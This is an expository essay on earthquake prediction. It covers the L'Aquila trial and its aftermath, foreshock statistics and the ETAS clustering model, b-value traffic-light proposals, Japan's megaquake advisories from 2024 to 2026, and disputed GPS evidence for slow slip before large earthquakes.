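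Many scientists saw the trial as an attack on science. The president of the Seismological Society of America wrote that prosecuting scientists for failing to predict an earthquake was a disservice to science and society. That misdescribes the charge, but Jordan made a better argument against the prosecution. He thought the failure to emphasise the increased hazard was perhaps regrettable, but he did not think individual scientists were criminally responsible for the inaction of an advisory system under stress, or for false statements by non-scientists.

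The trial also affects future advisers. If scientists can go to prison for understating a danger but face no penalty for overstating it, they will tend to overstate it or refuse to advise at all. When the probability on a given day is one in 10,000, overstating the danger could lead to a very large number of false alarms.

On the other reading, the courts were judging official communication. Blitz quotidiano calls the phrase "trial of science" mistaken because earthquake prediction was never the issue. This reading fits De Bernardinis's conviction well, since he made a false statement about a serious danger while acting in an official capacity. It fits the scientists' 2012 convictions much less well, because their formal conclusion was accurate and they did not make the false statement. The final rulings roughly followed this distinction, which seems reasonable, although it leaves open whether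 the advisers should have done more to make sure the public heard an accurate account of the risk.

Jordan's explanation of how the mistake happened is persuasive. Giuliani's predictions had turned the public debate into a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake was coming. Officials could not answer it, but they wanted to calm people, and many residents took their statements to mean no. The International Commission calls a statement that no earthquake will occur an "anti-alarm" and treats it as a kind of prediction. Anti-alarms are almost always correct. An official who knew nothing about earthquakes could have declared every day of the swarm safe and been wrong only on the day of the main shock.

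Max Wyss, who had led the review of nominated precursors in the 1990s, drew a different lesson from the case. In *Lessons from the conviction of the L'Aquila seven*, Wyss (2013) called the standard probabilistic assessment of earthquake hazard and risk ineffective. The assessment for L'Aquila was fairly good, since Italy's official 2004 hazard map had placed the city in one of the country's most dangerous zones, but it had not led to stronger buildings there.

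### The International Commission's findings and advice

The International Commission first met in L'Aquila five weeks after the earthquake. It published its main findings in October 2009, before the indictments, and its full report in 2011. It was not completely independent of the people whose conduct was in question, because Bertolaso appointed it and two of the scientists Billi later convicted, Franco Barberi and Enzo Boschi, advised it on forecasting procedures. But its members came from nine countries, and its conclusions about precursors agreed with those of earlier reviews.

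L'Aquila was a good place to look for precursors. Two laser strainmeters were running 1,400 metres underground in the Gran Sasso laboratory, about 20 kilometres from the epicentre, and recorded nothing unusual before the mainshock. Their records mean that any earlier slip where the mainshock began must have had less than 0.00005% of the mainshock's moment, equivalent to an earthquake of about magnitude 2.1. That limit is very close to the one from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake. A magnetic observatory 6 kilometres from the epicentre recorded no signal like the one claimed before Loma Prieta.

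After the earthquake, other researchers reported warm patches in satellite images, changes in the uranium content of a local spring and strange lights in the sky. The Commission found no convincing evidence that any of these was a diagnostic precursor. Nobody had properly established how often the warm patches appear when no earthquake follows, and a seven-year survey in California had found that they varied too much to show any significant link with earthquakes.

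The Commission also complained that papers reporting a signal before an earthquake are more likely to be published than papers reporting no signal, so nobody can count the misses. It still recommended basic research on precursors, particularly on recently discovered slow movements along plate boundaries, but was not optimistic that precursors would soon provide usable predictions.

The Commission's main practical advice was that the authorities should publish probabilities regularly, even very low ones, in quiet periods as well as during swarms. People could then learn what the figures mean before they were frightened, and see the probability rise and fall many times with no disaster. The Commission also thought that official silence leaves room for rumours and amateur predictions, which fairly describes L'Aquila in March 2009.

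It also recommended that scientists estimate the probabilities and civil authorities decide what to do about them, using thresholds set in advance after weighing costs and benefits. California had already used fixed thresholds for the 1992 alert at Parkfield. At L'Aquila, the Civil Protection Department had instead wanted its scientific advisers to reassure the public, which is not the role of scientists or the purpose of a risk assessment.

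Some seismologists doubt that daily or weekly probabilities are much use to the public. In 2014 Kelin Wang, who had investigated the Haicheng prediction, and Garry Rogers argued that earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate from day to day or week to week. Jordan and three colleagues maintained the same year that short-term forecasts can improve preparedness. The Commission accepted that nobody had convincingly shown short-term forecasts to be more beneficial than long-term hazard estimates, and that strict building codes are the most effective protection. It compared the early 2010 earthquakes in Chile and Haiti. Chile's released about 500 times as much energy but caused far less destruction for its size, largely because Chile enforces high building standards.

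### How Italy forecasts earthquakes now

Italy had no procedure for short-term forecasting when the swarm began. On the morning after the mainshock, the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology started producing experimental 24-hour aftershock forecasts. In later tests, these forecasts matched the aftershock sequence well.

The institute has since built a permanent system that combines three clustering models, giving more weight to those that have performed better. It estimates how many earthquakes to expect in the coming week in each cell of a grid covering the country, and updates the estimates at least once a day and after any earthquake of about magnitude 3.5 or more. Engineers have linked these estimates to data on buildings and population so they can calculate the expected number of deaths, injuries and homeless people in the following week. These figures are closer to what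 a civil protection officer needs than the probability of an earthquake of a given magnitude.

When the system started, its forecasts went to the Civil Protection Department and scientists, not to the public. Italy therefore followed the Commission's advice on calculating low probabilities sooner than its advice on publishing them. Deciding how to act on the forecasts has been harder still. Researchers had proposed cost–benefit analysis, but Azarbakht and Douglas (2022) found no comprehensive framework for such decisions in the technical literature.

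A clustering model also gives little warning of an earthquake that has no foreshocks. In August 2016 an earthquake of about magnitude 6 killed some 300 people in and around Amatrice, about 30 kilometres north of L'Aquila. No notable swarm came before it, so that week's forecast gave residents no particular reason to sleep outdoors.

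## 2011 to 2026: foreshocks that can be identified only afterwards

No notable swarm preceded the Amatrice earthquake, but the two largest earthquakes since the start of 2011 both had large foreshocks. On 9 March 2011 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Tohoku, in north-east Japan. A magnitude 9.0 followed 51 hours later, and about 18,000 people died or went missing, most of them in the tsunami. On 20 July 2025 a magnitude 7.4 struck off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, and a magnitude 8.8 followed nine days later.

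### What people knew in between

After the first Tohoku earthquake, a magnitude 7.3, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami advisory, and the sea rose by about half a metre. Several earthquakes above magnitude 6 followed, which is normal after a 7.3. The official long-term forecast for that coast was for earthquakes of around magnitude 7.5 to 8, so the 7.3 didn't seem unusual. No official warned of a much larger earthquake, and Japan had no procedure for giving such a warning.

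In Kamchatka the authorities issued a tsunami warning after the magnitude 7.4 earthquake and soon lifted it. Seismologists knew that this plate boundary could produce a giant earthquake, because it had produced a magnitude 9.0 in 1952, but that history gave them no more reason to expect one that week than in any other.

They could also have estimated the odds by scaling down the USGS's 5% chance of a larger earthquake within a week, as in the Haicheng and L'Aquila examples. After a magnitude 7.3, this gives about a 1% chance of magnitude 8 or above and a 0.1% chance of magnitude 9. For Kamchatka, the chance of at least an 8.8 within a week was about 0.2%, and none occurred that week. These chances are much higher than in an ordinary week, but anyone who had announced on 9 March 2011 that a magnitude 9 was coming would have had only about one chance in a thousand of being right.

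### Two rates that are easy to confuse

People who hear that a disaster had foreshocks often want to know what share of large earthquakes have them. That share can be high, but an official who has just recorded a magnitude 7 needs to know how often a larger earthquake follows, which can still be very rare.

Japan's Cabinet Office has published the counts behind the country's earthquake warnings in *南海トラフ地震臨時情報とは*. Between 1904 and 2021, the world had 1,529 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, the size that now triggers a Japanese advisory. In 19 cases, an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more followed within a week. The same catalogue has 108 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, the threshold for the higher level of warning. If the 19 cases involved 19 different earthquakes of that size, about 18% of the 108 had an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the preceding week. The true share is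 probably lower, since the 19 may include some earthquakes slightly below magnitude 8.

| | Earthquakes counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Had a foreshock** | Moderate Californian earthquakes, foreshock within three units of magnitude | 17 of 33 (52%) |
| | Major Italian earthquakes, foreshock of magnitude 4 or more within three days and 10 km | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| | Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more worldwide, magnitude 7 in the week before | at most about 18% |
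| **Became a foreshock** | Any earthquake, larger one nearby within a week | about 5% |
| | Magnitude 7 or more worldwide, great earthquake within a week | 19 of 1,529 (1.2%) |
| | Magnitude 8 or more worldwide, another great earthquake within a week | 9 of 108 (8%) |

The first three rates vary so much mainly because they use different definitions of a foreshock. A search that includes smaller foreshocks, or covers a longer period before the mainshock, will find more foreshocks but also produce more false alarms.

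### The ETAS model

The standard clustering model is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988. Every earthquake in the model can set off others, and these can set off more, much as infections spread. The expected rate of earthquakes at time $t$ and place $x$ is

$$\lambda(t,x) = \mu(x) + \sum_{i:\,t_i<t} K\,10^{\alpha(M_i-M_0)}\; g(t-t_i)\; h(x-x_i;\,M_i)$$

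Here $\mu(x)$ is the background rate, from the slow loading of faults. The sum adds a contribution from every past earthquake $i$, which had magnitude $M_i$ and struck at time $t_i$ and place $x_i$. $M_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. $K$ and $\alpha$ set how many earthquakes each one triggers, and $h$ describes how they thin out with distance, with a wider reach for larger earthquakes. The factor $g$ is Omori's law, scaled so that its total over all time is 1:

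$$g(t) = \frac{p-1}{c}\left(1+\frac{t}{c}\right)^{-p}$$

Finally, the model draws the magnitude of each new earthquake from the Gutenberg–Richter law, regardless of which earthquake triggered it. A magnitude 4 can therefore trigger a magnitude 7, though it rarely does. When it does, we call the magnitude 4 a foreshock, but nothing about it was unusual in the model.

*Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (Prabowo, Lippiello and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with $K = 0.038$, $\alpha = 0.8$, a b-value of 1.06 and a minimum magnitude of 3. With these values, a magnitude 7 earthquake directly triggers about 60 others on average, and a magnitude 5 about 1.5. Just under 1% of triggered earthquakes reach magnitude 5, so a little over 1% of magnitude 5 earthquakes will directly trigger one at least as large. The USGS's 5% suggests that real sequences are often more productive than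 these simulations. A catalogue with thousands of earthquakes will therefore contain many foreshocks even if no preparatory process precedes earthquakes.

### Ordinary triggering or slow slip

On one account, foreshocks are ordinary earthquakes that happen to trigger a larger one. An earthquake transfers stress to the rock around it, other patches break, and occasionally one of those breaks grows large. On the rival account, part of the fault starts to slip slowly before the mainshock, and foreshocks occur as the slip breaks small locked patches. If so, the slow slip is a real precursor, and foreshocks are evidence of it.

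Several patterns that seem to favour slow slip also appear in the triggering model. *Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity* found that simulated foreshocks become more frequent as the mainshock approaches and move towards its location. The acceleration comes from Omori's law, which implies that most triggered earthquakes occur soon after the one that set them off. When many sequences are aligned by the time of the mainshock, the foreshocks therefore cluster just before it. This acceleration appears in the average of many sequences and may be absent from any single one.

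*Mainshocks are aftershocks of conditional foreshocks* adds that the triggering model also produces a low b-value among foreshocks. Larger earthquakes trigger more earthquakes, so they are over-represented among those that happened to set off a mainshock. Selecting sequences because a large earthquake followed is enough to lower the b-value. The average acceleration is also the same before small and large mainshocks, so it doesn't indicate how large the mainshock will be.

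The slow-slip account could be more useful. Prabowo and colleagues also simulated a version of it in which a coming earthquake of magnitude $M$ has, on average,

$$0.05 \times 10^{0.54(M-3)}$$

extra foreshocks. That is about 0.6 for a magnitude 5 and seven for a magnitude 7. In such a world, an unusually rich sequence of foreshocks would be some evidence that a large earthquake was coming. Prabowo and colleagues present this as a limiting case for testing methods, and note that triggering and slow slip may both contribute to real sequences.

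The 2011 Tohoku earthquake is one of the better cases for slow slip before a mainshock. In 2012 Aitaro Kato and colleagues reported that small earthquakes had twice migrated along the plate boundary towards the point where the mainshock began, first in February 2011 and again after the magnitude 7.3 foreshock. They inferred that slow slip was spreading towards that point and adding stress there. But some slow slip is normal after a magnitude 7 earthquake, and usually no larger earthquake follows.

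The 1999 Izmit earthquake in Turkey shows how hard it is to decide between the two accounts. A series of foreshocks occurred in the 44 minutes before it. In 2011 Michel Bouchon and colleagues concluded that the foreshocks repeatedly broke the same small patch, which would require something to reload it within minutes, presumably slow slip around it. In 2018 William Ellsworth and Fatih Bulut located the foreshocks more precisely and found that each had broken a patch next to the previous one, so each could have loaded the next without slow slip. The conclusion depended on locating the foreshocks to within a few hundred metres, which was done years afterwards and would be very hard to do during the 44 minutes.

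### The southern California dispute

In 2019 Daniel Trugman and Zachary Ross seemed to show that foreshocks were much more common than seismologists had thought. They used a new earthquake catalogue for southern California that included about ten times as many small earthquakes as the standard one. For each of 46 mainshocks of magnitude 4 or more, they counted the earthquakes within 10 kilometres during the previous 20 days and compared the count with the usual local rate. Activity was significantly higher than usual before 33 of the 46 mainshocks, or 72%.

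The comparison assumed that ordinary earthquakes occur independently at a steady rate. Suppose an area averages ten small earthquakes in 20 days. If they were independent, 19 or more would occur in less than 1% of such periods, and a researcher would call that many significant. But if they come in bursts of five, the average is two bursts, and 19 or more earthquakes means at least four bursts, which happens about 14% of the time.

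Martijn van den Ende and Jean-Paul Ampuero reanalysed the same mainshocks in 2020. The share preceded by raised activity fell to about a third under a different statistical test, and to roughly a fifth once they allowed for clustering. The next year Luc Moutote and colleagues studied a similar set and found that only ten of 53 mainshocks were preceded by more activity than the ETAS model could explain.

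The dispute isn't quite over, because a small excess of earthquakes before mainshocks may remain. *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* (2023) compared the counts in windows of 1 to 40 days before real mainshocks with control counts. It then repeated the test on ten simulated ETAS catalogues and found that the model did not fully reproduce the increase in the real data. Slow slip could explain the difference, but so could groundwater that sets off swarms or a version of ETAS that fits some parts of California badly, so the difference is weak evidence for any one of them.

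Even the number of foreshocks depends on how researchers group earthquakes into clusters. A common method scores how closely two earthquakes are linked by

$$\eta = \tau\, r^D\, 10^{-bM}$$

where $\tau$ is the time between them, $r$ is the distance, $D$ describes how earthquakes are scattered across the map, and a low score means a close link. Researchers normally use the magnitude $M$ of the earlier earthquake, since larger earthquakes trigger more. Prabowo and colleagues tried using the later one. For a magnitude 3 followed by a magnitude 5, that lowers the score by a factor of about 130, so the method is much more likely to count the magnitude 3 as a foreshock.

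The reversed method recovered more of the small foreshocks in the simulations and found more foreshocks in southern California. It may well be the better way to count them. But it requires the magnitude of the mainshock, so nobody can use it to recognise a foreshock before the mainshock happens.

### A traffic light for large earthquakes

In *Nature* in 2019, Laura Gulia and Stefan Wiemer, who had studied the drop in b-value that preceded the L'Aquila earthquake, proposed a more ambitious traffic-light system based on the b-value of the small earthquakes that follow a large one. If the b-value rises at least 10% above its usual level for that fault, the light is green, and the sequence should die away. If it falls at least 10% below that level, the light is red, and a larger earthquake may be coming. Anything in between is orange.

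The b-value is thought to be a rough gauge of stress. *Non-randomness of Japan megaquakes implied by stress recovery and accumulation* (Nanjo, Hori and Iwata, 2025) reviews laboratory experiments in which the b-value falls as stress rises, and field data that mostly agree. A mainshock should relieve stress on its fault and raise the b-value. If the b-value falls instead, the stress may remain.

Gulia and Wiemer developed the rule on two 2016 sequences in which a larger earthquake had followed the first, Amatrice and Norcia in Italy and Kumamoto in Japan. They then tested it on 58 sequences and reported 95% accuracy. But if about one large earthquake in 20 turns out to be a foreshock, a light that always showed green would also be right 95% of the time. The important test is how well the rule does on the few sequences in which a larger earthquake followed, and two of those had been used to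 develop it.

Small samples are another difficulty. The standard error of a b-value estimated from $N$ earthquakes is roughly

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 earthquakes the error is 10%, the same as the threshold, so the light would turn red about 16% of the time even if the true b-value had not changed. With 400 earthquakes this falls to about 2%. But in the first hours after a large earthquake, the shaking hides many small ones from the network, which makes the b-value look too low.

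Two new sequences soon allowed a test of the rule: Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019 (magnitude 6.4, then 7.1) and Puerto Rico in January 2020 (largest magnitude 6.4). Kelian Dascher-Cousineau, Thorne Lay and Emily Brodsky found that the b-value at Ridgecrest indicated a raised risk before the 7.1, as the rule would predict. But the result depended strongly on expert judgement, and when they varied the settings within reasonable limits, the light was most often orange. In Puerto Rico the b-value dropped before the largest earthquake and stayed low afterwards, which should have meant that a still larger one was coming, but none had come by the time they published.

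Gulia and Wiemer objected to some of the critics' settings. In their own analysis of Ridgecrest, with Gianfranco Vannucci, the light was red after the 6.4 and green after the 7.1. This result is encouraging, and they may be right that the critics misapplied the rule. But they ran the analysis after the 7.1, and sequences of this kind are so rare that a convincing prospective test will probably take decades.

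A low b-value can also last for many years. Nanjo and colleagues found that it had gradually fallen to about 0.6 before the Tohoku earthquake in the area that slipped most, and has been near 1 there since. Off Hokkaido, further north, it has been falling since about 2008 and has reached 0.5 to 0.6. That area is near the source of a giant 17th-century earthquake, and larger earthquakes there have also been unusually infrequent since 2008. Nanjo and colleagues infer high stress and a fairly regular cycle of giant earthquakes. They may be right, but the decline had lasted about 17 years by the end of their data in June 2025. This may be a reason to build sea walls, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to evacuate.

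### Japan stops trying to predict the Tokai earthquake

Japan is the only country to have based a national emergency law on short-term earthquake prediction. The law concerned the Nankai Trough, where one plate slides beneath south-west Japan. Great earthquakes occur there every 100 to 150 years, most recently in 1944 and 1946. Those two earthquakes did not rupture the trough's eastern end, in the Tokai region, and in 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned that it could rupture at any time.

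Parliament passed the law in 1978. *Start of Nankai Trough Earthquake Information* (Shimoyama, Fukuyama and colleagues, 2021) describes how the JMA became responsible for announcements based on a prediction of the Tokai earthquake. The agency watched a dense network of strainmeters, and a panel of seismologists would meet if several showed unusual changes. If the panel decided the earthquake was imminent, the prime minister would declare an emergency, trains would stop, and schools and many businesses would close.

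The plan depended on the slow-slip account. The main evidence for it came from surveyors near Kakegawa, who could not get their levelling measurements to agree in the hours before the 1944 earthquake. The ground may have been tilting as the fault began to slip. But this was a single case, and it relied on the same delicate technique that had produced the Palmdale bulge.

The panel was also supposed to give a yes-or-no answer. Its chairman, Kiyoo Mogi, wanted an intermediate level of warning for uncertain cases and resigned in 1996 when the government would not add one. A few years later, satellite positioning showed that the plate boundary beneath the western part of the region was slipping slowly. The slip lasted about five years, and no earthquake followed.

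No prime minister ever declared the emergency. The Kobe earthquake of 1995 killed about 5,500 people directly, and the Tohoku earthquake killed many more. Both struck outside the region the law was designed to protect. The national disaster council eventually concluded that reliable prediction was too difficult with current knowledge. According to a leaflet from Shimada City, in the Tokai region, the special Tokai notices ended on 1 November 2017.

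### Advisories with a stated probability

The replacement rests on a much weaker claim, that a magnitude 7 earthquake is sometimes followed by one of magnitude 8 or more. After a magnitude 7, the government now asks people to take extra care for a week. Yasumoto (2026), in *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題*, traces this approach to the foreshock two days before the Tohoku earthquake and to the worldwide counts of such sequences that officials compiled afterwards.

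The rules for the Nankai Trough date from May 2019. The JMA monitors the area around the clock, and an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more leads to an immediate expert review, as explained by Hirata, in *はじめて発表された南海トラフ地震臨時情報*. The outcome depends mainly on the moment magnitude, which takes longer to calculate:

- **Magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary:** a "megaquake warning". People who could not escape a tsunami in time leave their homes for a week.
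- **Magnitude 7 or more:** a "megaquake advisory". Life continues as normal, but people check their supplies and escape routes and sleep ready to leave.
- **Unusual slow slip on the plate boundary:** also an advisory, which stays in force for about as long again as the slip lasted.

The Cabinet Office puts the chance of a great earthquake within a week at about 10% after a warning, 1% after an advisory and 0.1% in normal times. The chance after an advisory is therefore about 10 times the normal chance. The 0.1% figure agrees with the official long-term forecast, which gave a 70 to 80% chance in 30 years, or about 0.09% a week at a constant rate.

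The 1% is the worldwide frequency. The Japanese government did not multiply it to account for the earthquake supposedly being due, whereas the planners at Parkfield had multiplied theirs. The government's choice seems wise, but it isn't clear how well the figure applies to the Nankai Trough, where nobody has confirmed a case of a magnitude 7 earthquake leading to a great one within a week. The higher level has a local precedent from 1854, when two great earthquakes struck neighbouring parts of the trough little more than a day apart.

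Japan started a similar system for the coast from Hokkaido to Sanriku in December 2022. By December 2026 the two systems had produced three advisories and no warnings.

| | August 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Nankai Trough | Hokkaido and Sanriku | Hokkaido and Sanriku |
| First earthquake | Magnitude 7.1 | Magnitude 7.5 | Magnitude 7.7 |
| Stated chance within a week | About one in several hundred | About 1% | About 1% |
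| Public cost | Cancelled trips, closed beaches, slower trains, some panic buying | Few changed plans | Shelters opened, but few people used them |
| Great earthquake within the week | No | No | No |

### August 2024

The first advisory followed a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu at 4:42 p.m. on 8 August 2024. According to the official timetable in Morikubo's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報の発表を踏まえた政府の対応等について*, the JMA announced a review at 5 p.m., the experts met half an hour later, and the advisory came out at 7:15 p.m. and expired at 5 p.m. on 15 August. Officials put the chance of a great earthquake at about one in several hundred, based on an older count of past cases.

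The alert came the week before a major summer holiday. Authorities closed a dozen beaches in Wakayama prefecture alone, and organisers cancelled firework displays. Some railways slowed or suspended trains. Hotels lost thousands of bookings, according to Arab News' *Thousands cancel trips in Japan after megaquake alert* (2024). The prime minister, Fumio Kishida, urged people to carry on with their holidays, but he had called off a trip abroad at the last minute. Jiji Press' *南海トラフ情報、発信検証へ* (2024) reports that some officials thought this had undermined the message. One source close to the prime minister's office complained that some places had overreacted.

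Yasumoto's surveys suggest that people also did too little. In the first survey, only 16% of those who had heard the advisory said they had checked their food and water, and 7% said they had checked whether their furniture was secured against falling. In a second survey three months later, people who had already prepared were the most likely to have done more, and fewer than 5% of those with unsecured furniture had secured it. By contrast, 36% of people with a trip planned for the week of the advisory changed or cancelled it, and those going outside the danger area were about as likely to do so as those going into it.

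Cancelling a trip is hard to call irrational, because being stranded far from home after a disaster is a real risk and cancelling is easier than bolting a wardrobe to the wall. But cancelling a trip to a safe area does not protect anyone from a tsunami on the Nankai coast.

On 22 August the JMA reported that it had seen no notable change in how firmly the plates were locked. The agency's *南海トラフ地震関連解説情報（第８号）について* (2024) also warned that a great earthquake could strike without unusual activity beforehand. If the worldwide rate of at most 18% applies here, at least four in five great earthquakes will come without an advisory.

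The Cabinet Office's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報(巨大地震注意)発表を受けての防災対応に関する検証と改善方策* (2024) found that too few people had known about the system and that some local authorities had been unsure how to respond. The Cabinet Office promised prompt joint press conferences and clearer diagrams. The next earthquake to prompt an assessment struck in January 2025, also off Kyushu. Its moment magnitude was below 7, so the JMA issued no advisory.

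### December 2025 and April 2026

Late on 8 December 2025, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori, at the northern end of Japan's main island. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8* records that the JMA issued the first advisory for Hokkaido and Sanriku at 2 a.m. the next day. The advisory expired a week later, and KBAY's *Japan warns of slightly increased risk of mega quake* reports that no megaquake occurred.

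Of the people who had heard the December advisory, 1.2% changed their travel or leisure plans, compared with about 3% of those who had heard the August 2024 advisory. The 36% figure for August counts only people who had trips planned. The December advisory came in the middle of the night and outside the holiday season, so the difference may have little to do with how people judged the risk.

The third advisory followed a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off Sanriku on 20 April 2026. Officials put the chance of a megaquake in the following week at 1% and stressed that this was not a prediction, according to CP24's *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026). The advisory covered 182 municipalities in seven prefectures, and the government lifted it on 27 April (Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026)). A magnitude 6.2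 earthquake shook Hokkaido early that morning, but the Associated Press (2026) notes that it lay outside the advisory area. It was deep inland and far too small to count as a success for the advisory.

Other recent earthquakes have led to more ordinary warnings. After a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Kumamoto in July 2026, the JMA told people to expect more shaking of the same strength for about a week, and cited the 2016 sequence there (Kudo (2026), in *熊本県で震度7、気象庁「今後2～3日は最大震度7程度に注意」*). In November a magnitude 5.7 earthquake in Shizuoka, in the old Tokai region, injured at least 27 people there and in neighbouring Aichi. Chen (2026) reports in *日本九州與東海地區連環地震* that the agency denied any link to a great Nankai earthquake.

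### Can anyone tell whether the advisories work?

Three advisories without a great earthquake are no evidence against the stated probability. If each had a 1% chance of being followed by one, there would be a 97% chance that none was. Rejecting the 1% figure at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 300 advisories in a row without a great earthquake. The worldwide count is therefore likely to remain the main evidence for a long time.

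Officials designed the system with the Tohoku pair in mind, so the pair can't serve as an independent test, but it does show how an advisory could help. Under today's rules, the magnitude 7.3 on 9 March 2011 would have triggered an advisory that was still in force when the mainshock struck two days later. About nine in ten of the victims drowned, and some of them might have left sooner if they had spent those two days with a bag packed and an escape route in mind. In Kamchatka, a one-week advisory would have expired more than two days before the magnitude 8.8. A two-week advisory would have covered it, but would also have doubled the disruption after every magnitude 7 that wasn't followed by a larger earthquake.

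The benefits depend on how people respond to a 1% chance. The city of Rikuzentakata, which the 2011 tsunami devastated, surveyed 1,000 residents about the April 2026 advisory, and 47% replied. Kanno (2026) reports in *認知度は58％まで向上* that 90% of respondents thought such advisories were necessary and 34% had checked their emergency supplies. But 31% had done nothing in particular, and only six people used the shelter that the city opened on the first night.

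Someone who lives through 20 such advisories has an 82% chance of never seeing one followed by the earthquake it warns of. Yoshio Nakamura, the head of the city's disaster office, expects residents to get used to the advisories. He is watching to see whether they get into the habit of checking their supplies each time or learn that they can safely do nothing.

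## 2017 to 2026: satellite positioning, machine learning and maps of fault stress

Japan's advisories rely on a count of past earthquakes because nobody has found a signal that shows which magnitude 7 earthquakes will lead to larger ones. Since 2017 researchers have looked for better signals in satellite positioning records and the background noise that seismometers pick up, and have used machine learning to look for them in the sounds of small artificial faults. The most impressive recent success came from an older idea, mapping b-values. A map published in 2019 pointed to roughly where the Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026 would begin.

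### Adding up 3,026 satellite records

If a fault slips slowly before an earthquake, the ground above it should move too. GPS stations can record their positions every five minutes, but errors of around a centimetre would normally hide such a small movement. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, of Côte d'Azur University in France, tried to detect it by adding together 3,026 records, each covering the 48 hours before an earthquake. The records came from stations within 500 kilometres of 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

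Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, set out the method and reply to its critics. For each earthquake they supposed that a small patch of fault had begun to slip early, at the point where the rupture later started and in the same direction. They calculated how this would move each station, and then compared the calculated movement with the recorded one:

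$$S(t) = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\mathbf{u}_{ij}(t)\cdot \mathbf{g}_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_{ij}(t)$ is the recorded movement of station $j$ at time $t$ before earthquake $i$, $\mathbf{g}_{ij}$ is the calculated movement and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the station's usual noise. The product is positive if the station moved in the expected direction, negative if it moved the opposite way and zero if it moved at right angles to the expected direction. Random errors should mostly cancel in the sum, which researchers call a stack, while the signal from real slip should add up. If the errors were fully independent, stacking 3,026 equally good records would give a common signal a signal-to-noise ratio about 55 times (the square root of 3,026) that of a single record.

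The stack fluctuated for 46 hours and then rose during the last two. After smoothing, its final value was 1.82 times the highest earlier one. Bletery and Nocquet repeated the calculation for 100,000 random periods at the same stations. The ratio was at least as high in 0.3% of them, and it followed an equally steady rise in 0.03%. If the rise reflects real fault slip, the average earthquake in the set followed about two hours of accelerating slip, equivalent in size to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

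### Noise that neighbouring stations share

However, errors at different stations are correlated, because inaccurate satellite orbits or atmospheric effects can make a whole network seem to shift together. This shared error would largely cancel if the stations surrounded the fault, because slip would move them in different directions. But the 2011 Tohoku earthquake began offshore, and the Japanese stations were all on land to the west. Slow slip would have moved nearly all of them eastwards, so a false eastward shift of the network would look much like slip.

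Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, two earthquake geologists, soon reanalysed the published data. When they removed the noise that stations in a network had in common, the two-hour rise disappeared (Owen, 2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*). Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to estimate the shared noise. They also found that the shared noise alone produced a similar rise.

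They replied that the correction might also remove real slip, because slip moves even distant stations slightly. When they added artificial slip to real noise and applied the correction, the artificial slip vanished, which shows that the correction can hide a real signal. But with noise from other periods, the correction generally made the artificial slip easier to see.

They also argued that the rise matched the earthquakes too well to be noise. It was strongest when they used each earthquake's true location, and it weakened when they changed the assumed direction of slip by more than 30 degrees. I think their most informative test was to keep the real records but shuffle the calculated movements among the stations for each earthquake.

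Much of the rise survived the shuffling, which should have removed it if it came from slip. The final value was typically 1.23 times the earlier maximum, compared with 1.79 for the correct arrangement, and 6.5% of the shuffled versions matched or exceeded the correct one. That is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and is much weaker evidence than the 0.03%.

The stack also depends heavily on a few of its 90 earthquakes, because those with many nearby stations get the most weight. One earthquake in Baja California in 2010 supplies about a fifth of the total weight, and the rise is much weaker without it and the next two by weight. By the standard formula for unequal weights, the 90 earthquakes carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

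Bletery and Nocquet found the best evidence for the claim when they added recent earthquakes, bringing the total to 109. The new earthquakes made up more than a third of the weight, and the final value rose to 2.1 times the earlier maximum. However, the rise was no longer steady up to the end, and they now consider steadiness a poor measure. They also withdrew a separate claim about a rhythmic signal before the Tohoku earthquake.

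Hirose, Kato and Kimura, in *Did Short‐Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku‐Oki Earthquake?*, applied a similar method to tiltmeter records, which don't share the errors of GPS. They found no acceleration in the last two hours before the earthquake and concluded that any slip was equivalent to less than a magnitude 6.4 earthquake. This rules out the magnitude 6.9 slip that the GPS records had suggested, which would be more than five times as large by moment, but it doesn't rule out a smaller slip.

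Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the stacking method to 24 stations near the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey in 2023. They found several hours of apparent acceleration, but it vanished when they processed the data continuously instead of joining separate daily solutions, which can leave a jump at midnight. This is a good reason to reprocess the data for the other earthquakes. Midnight jumps can't fully explain the stacked signal, though, because midnight falls in the last two hours before an earthquake in only about one case in twelve, and the Turkish earthquake supplies little more than 2% of the weight in the updated stack.

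By contrast, a 2025 conference abstract, *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Aseismic Slip Preceding the 2011 Tohoku-Oki Earthquake*, draws on data from seabed pressure sensors, which were much closer to the fault. It reports that slow slip spread south from the magnitude 7.3 foreshock and sped up again about seven hours before the mainshock. This is useful evidence about Tohoku, but slow slip is common after a magnitude 7 earthquake.

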